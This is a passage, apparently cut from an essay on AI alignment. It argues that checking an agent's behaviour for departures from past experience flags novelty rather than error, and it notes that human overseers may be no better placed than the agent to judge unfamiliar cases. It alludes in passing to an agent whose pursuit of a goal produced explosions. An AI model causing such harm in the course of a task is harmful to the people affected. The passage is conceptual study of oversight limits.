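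Even then, the comparison detects novelty rather than error. An excellent new way of rescuing people would have looked just as suspicious as the explosions. If the diner used the same test, it would flag her first dinner at the Ethiopian restaurant, however good it was, but not another bowl of noodles, even if the broth contained lead. A person can help the agent separate good surprises from bad ones if that person can judge them. Anyone can see that the explosions are bad, but a person asked whether a suffering computer program matters might have no more experience of such minds than the agent does.
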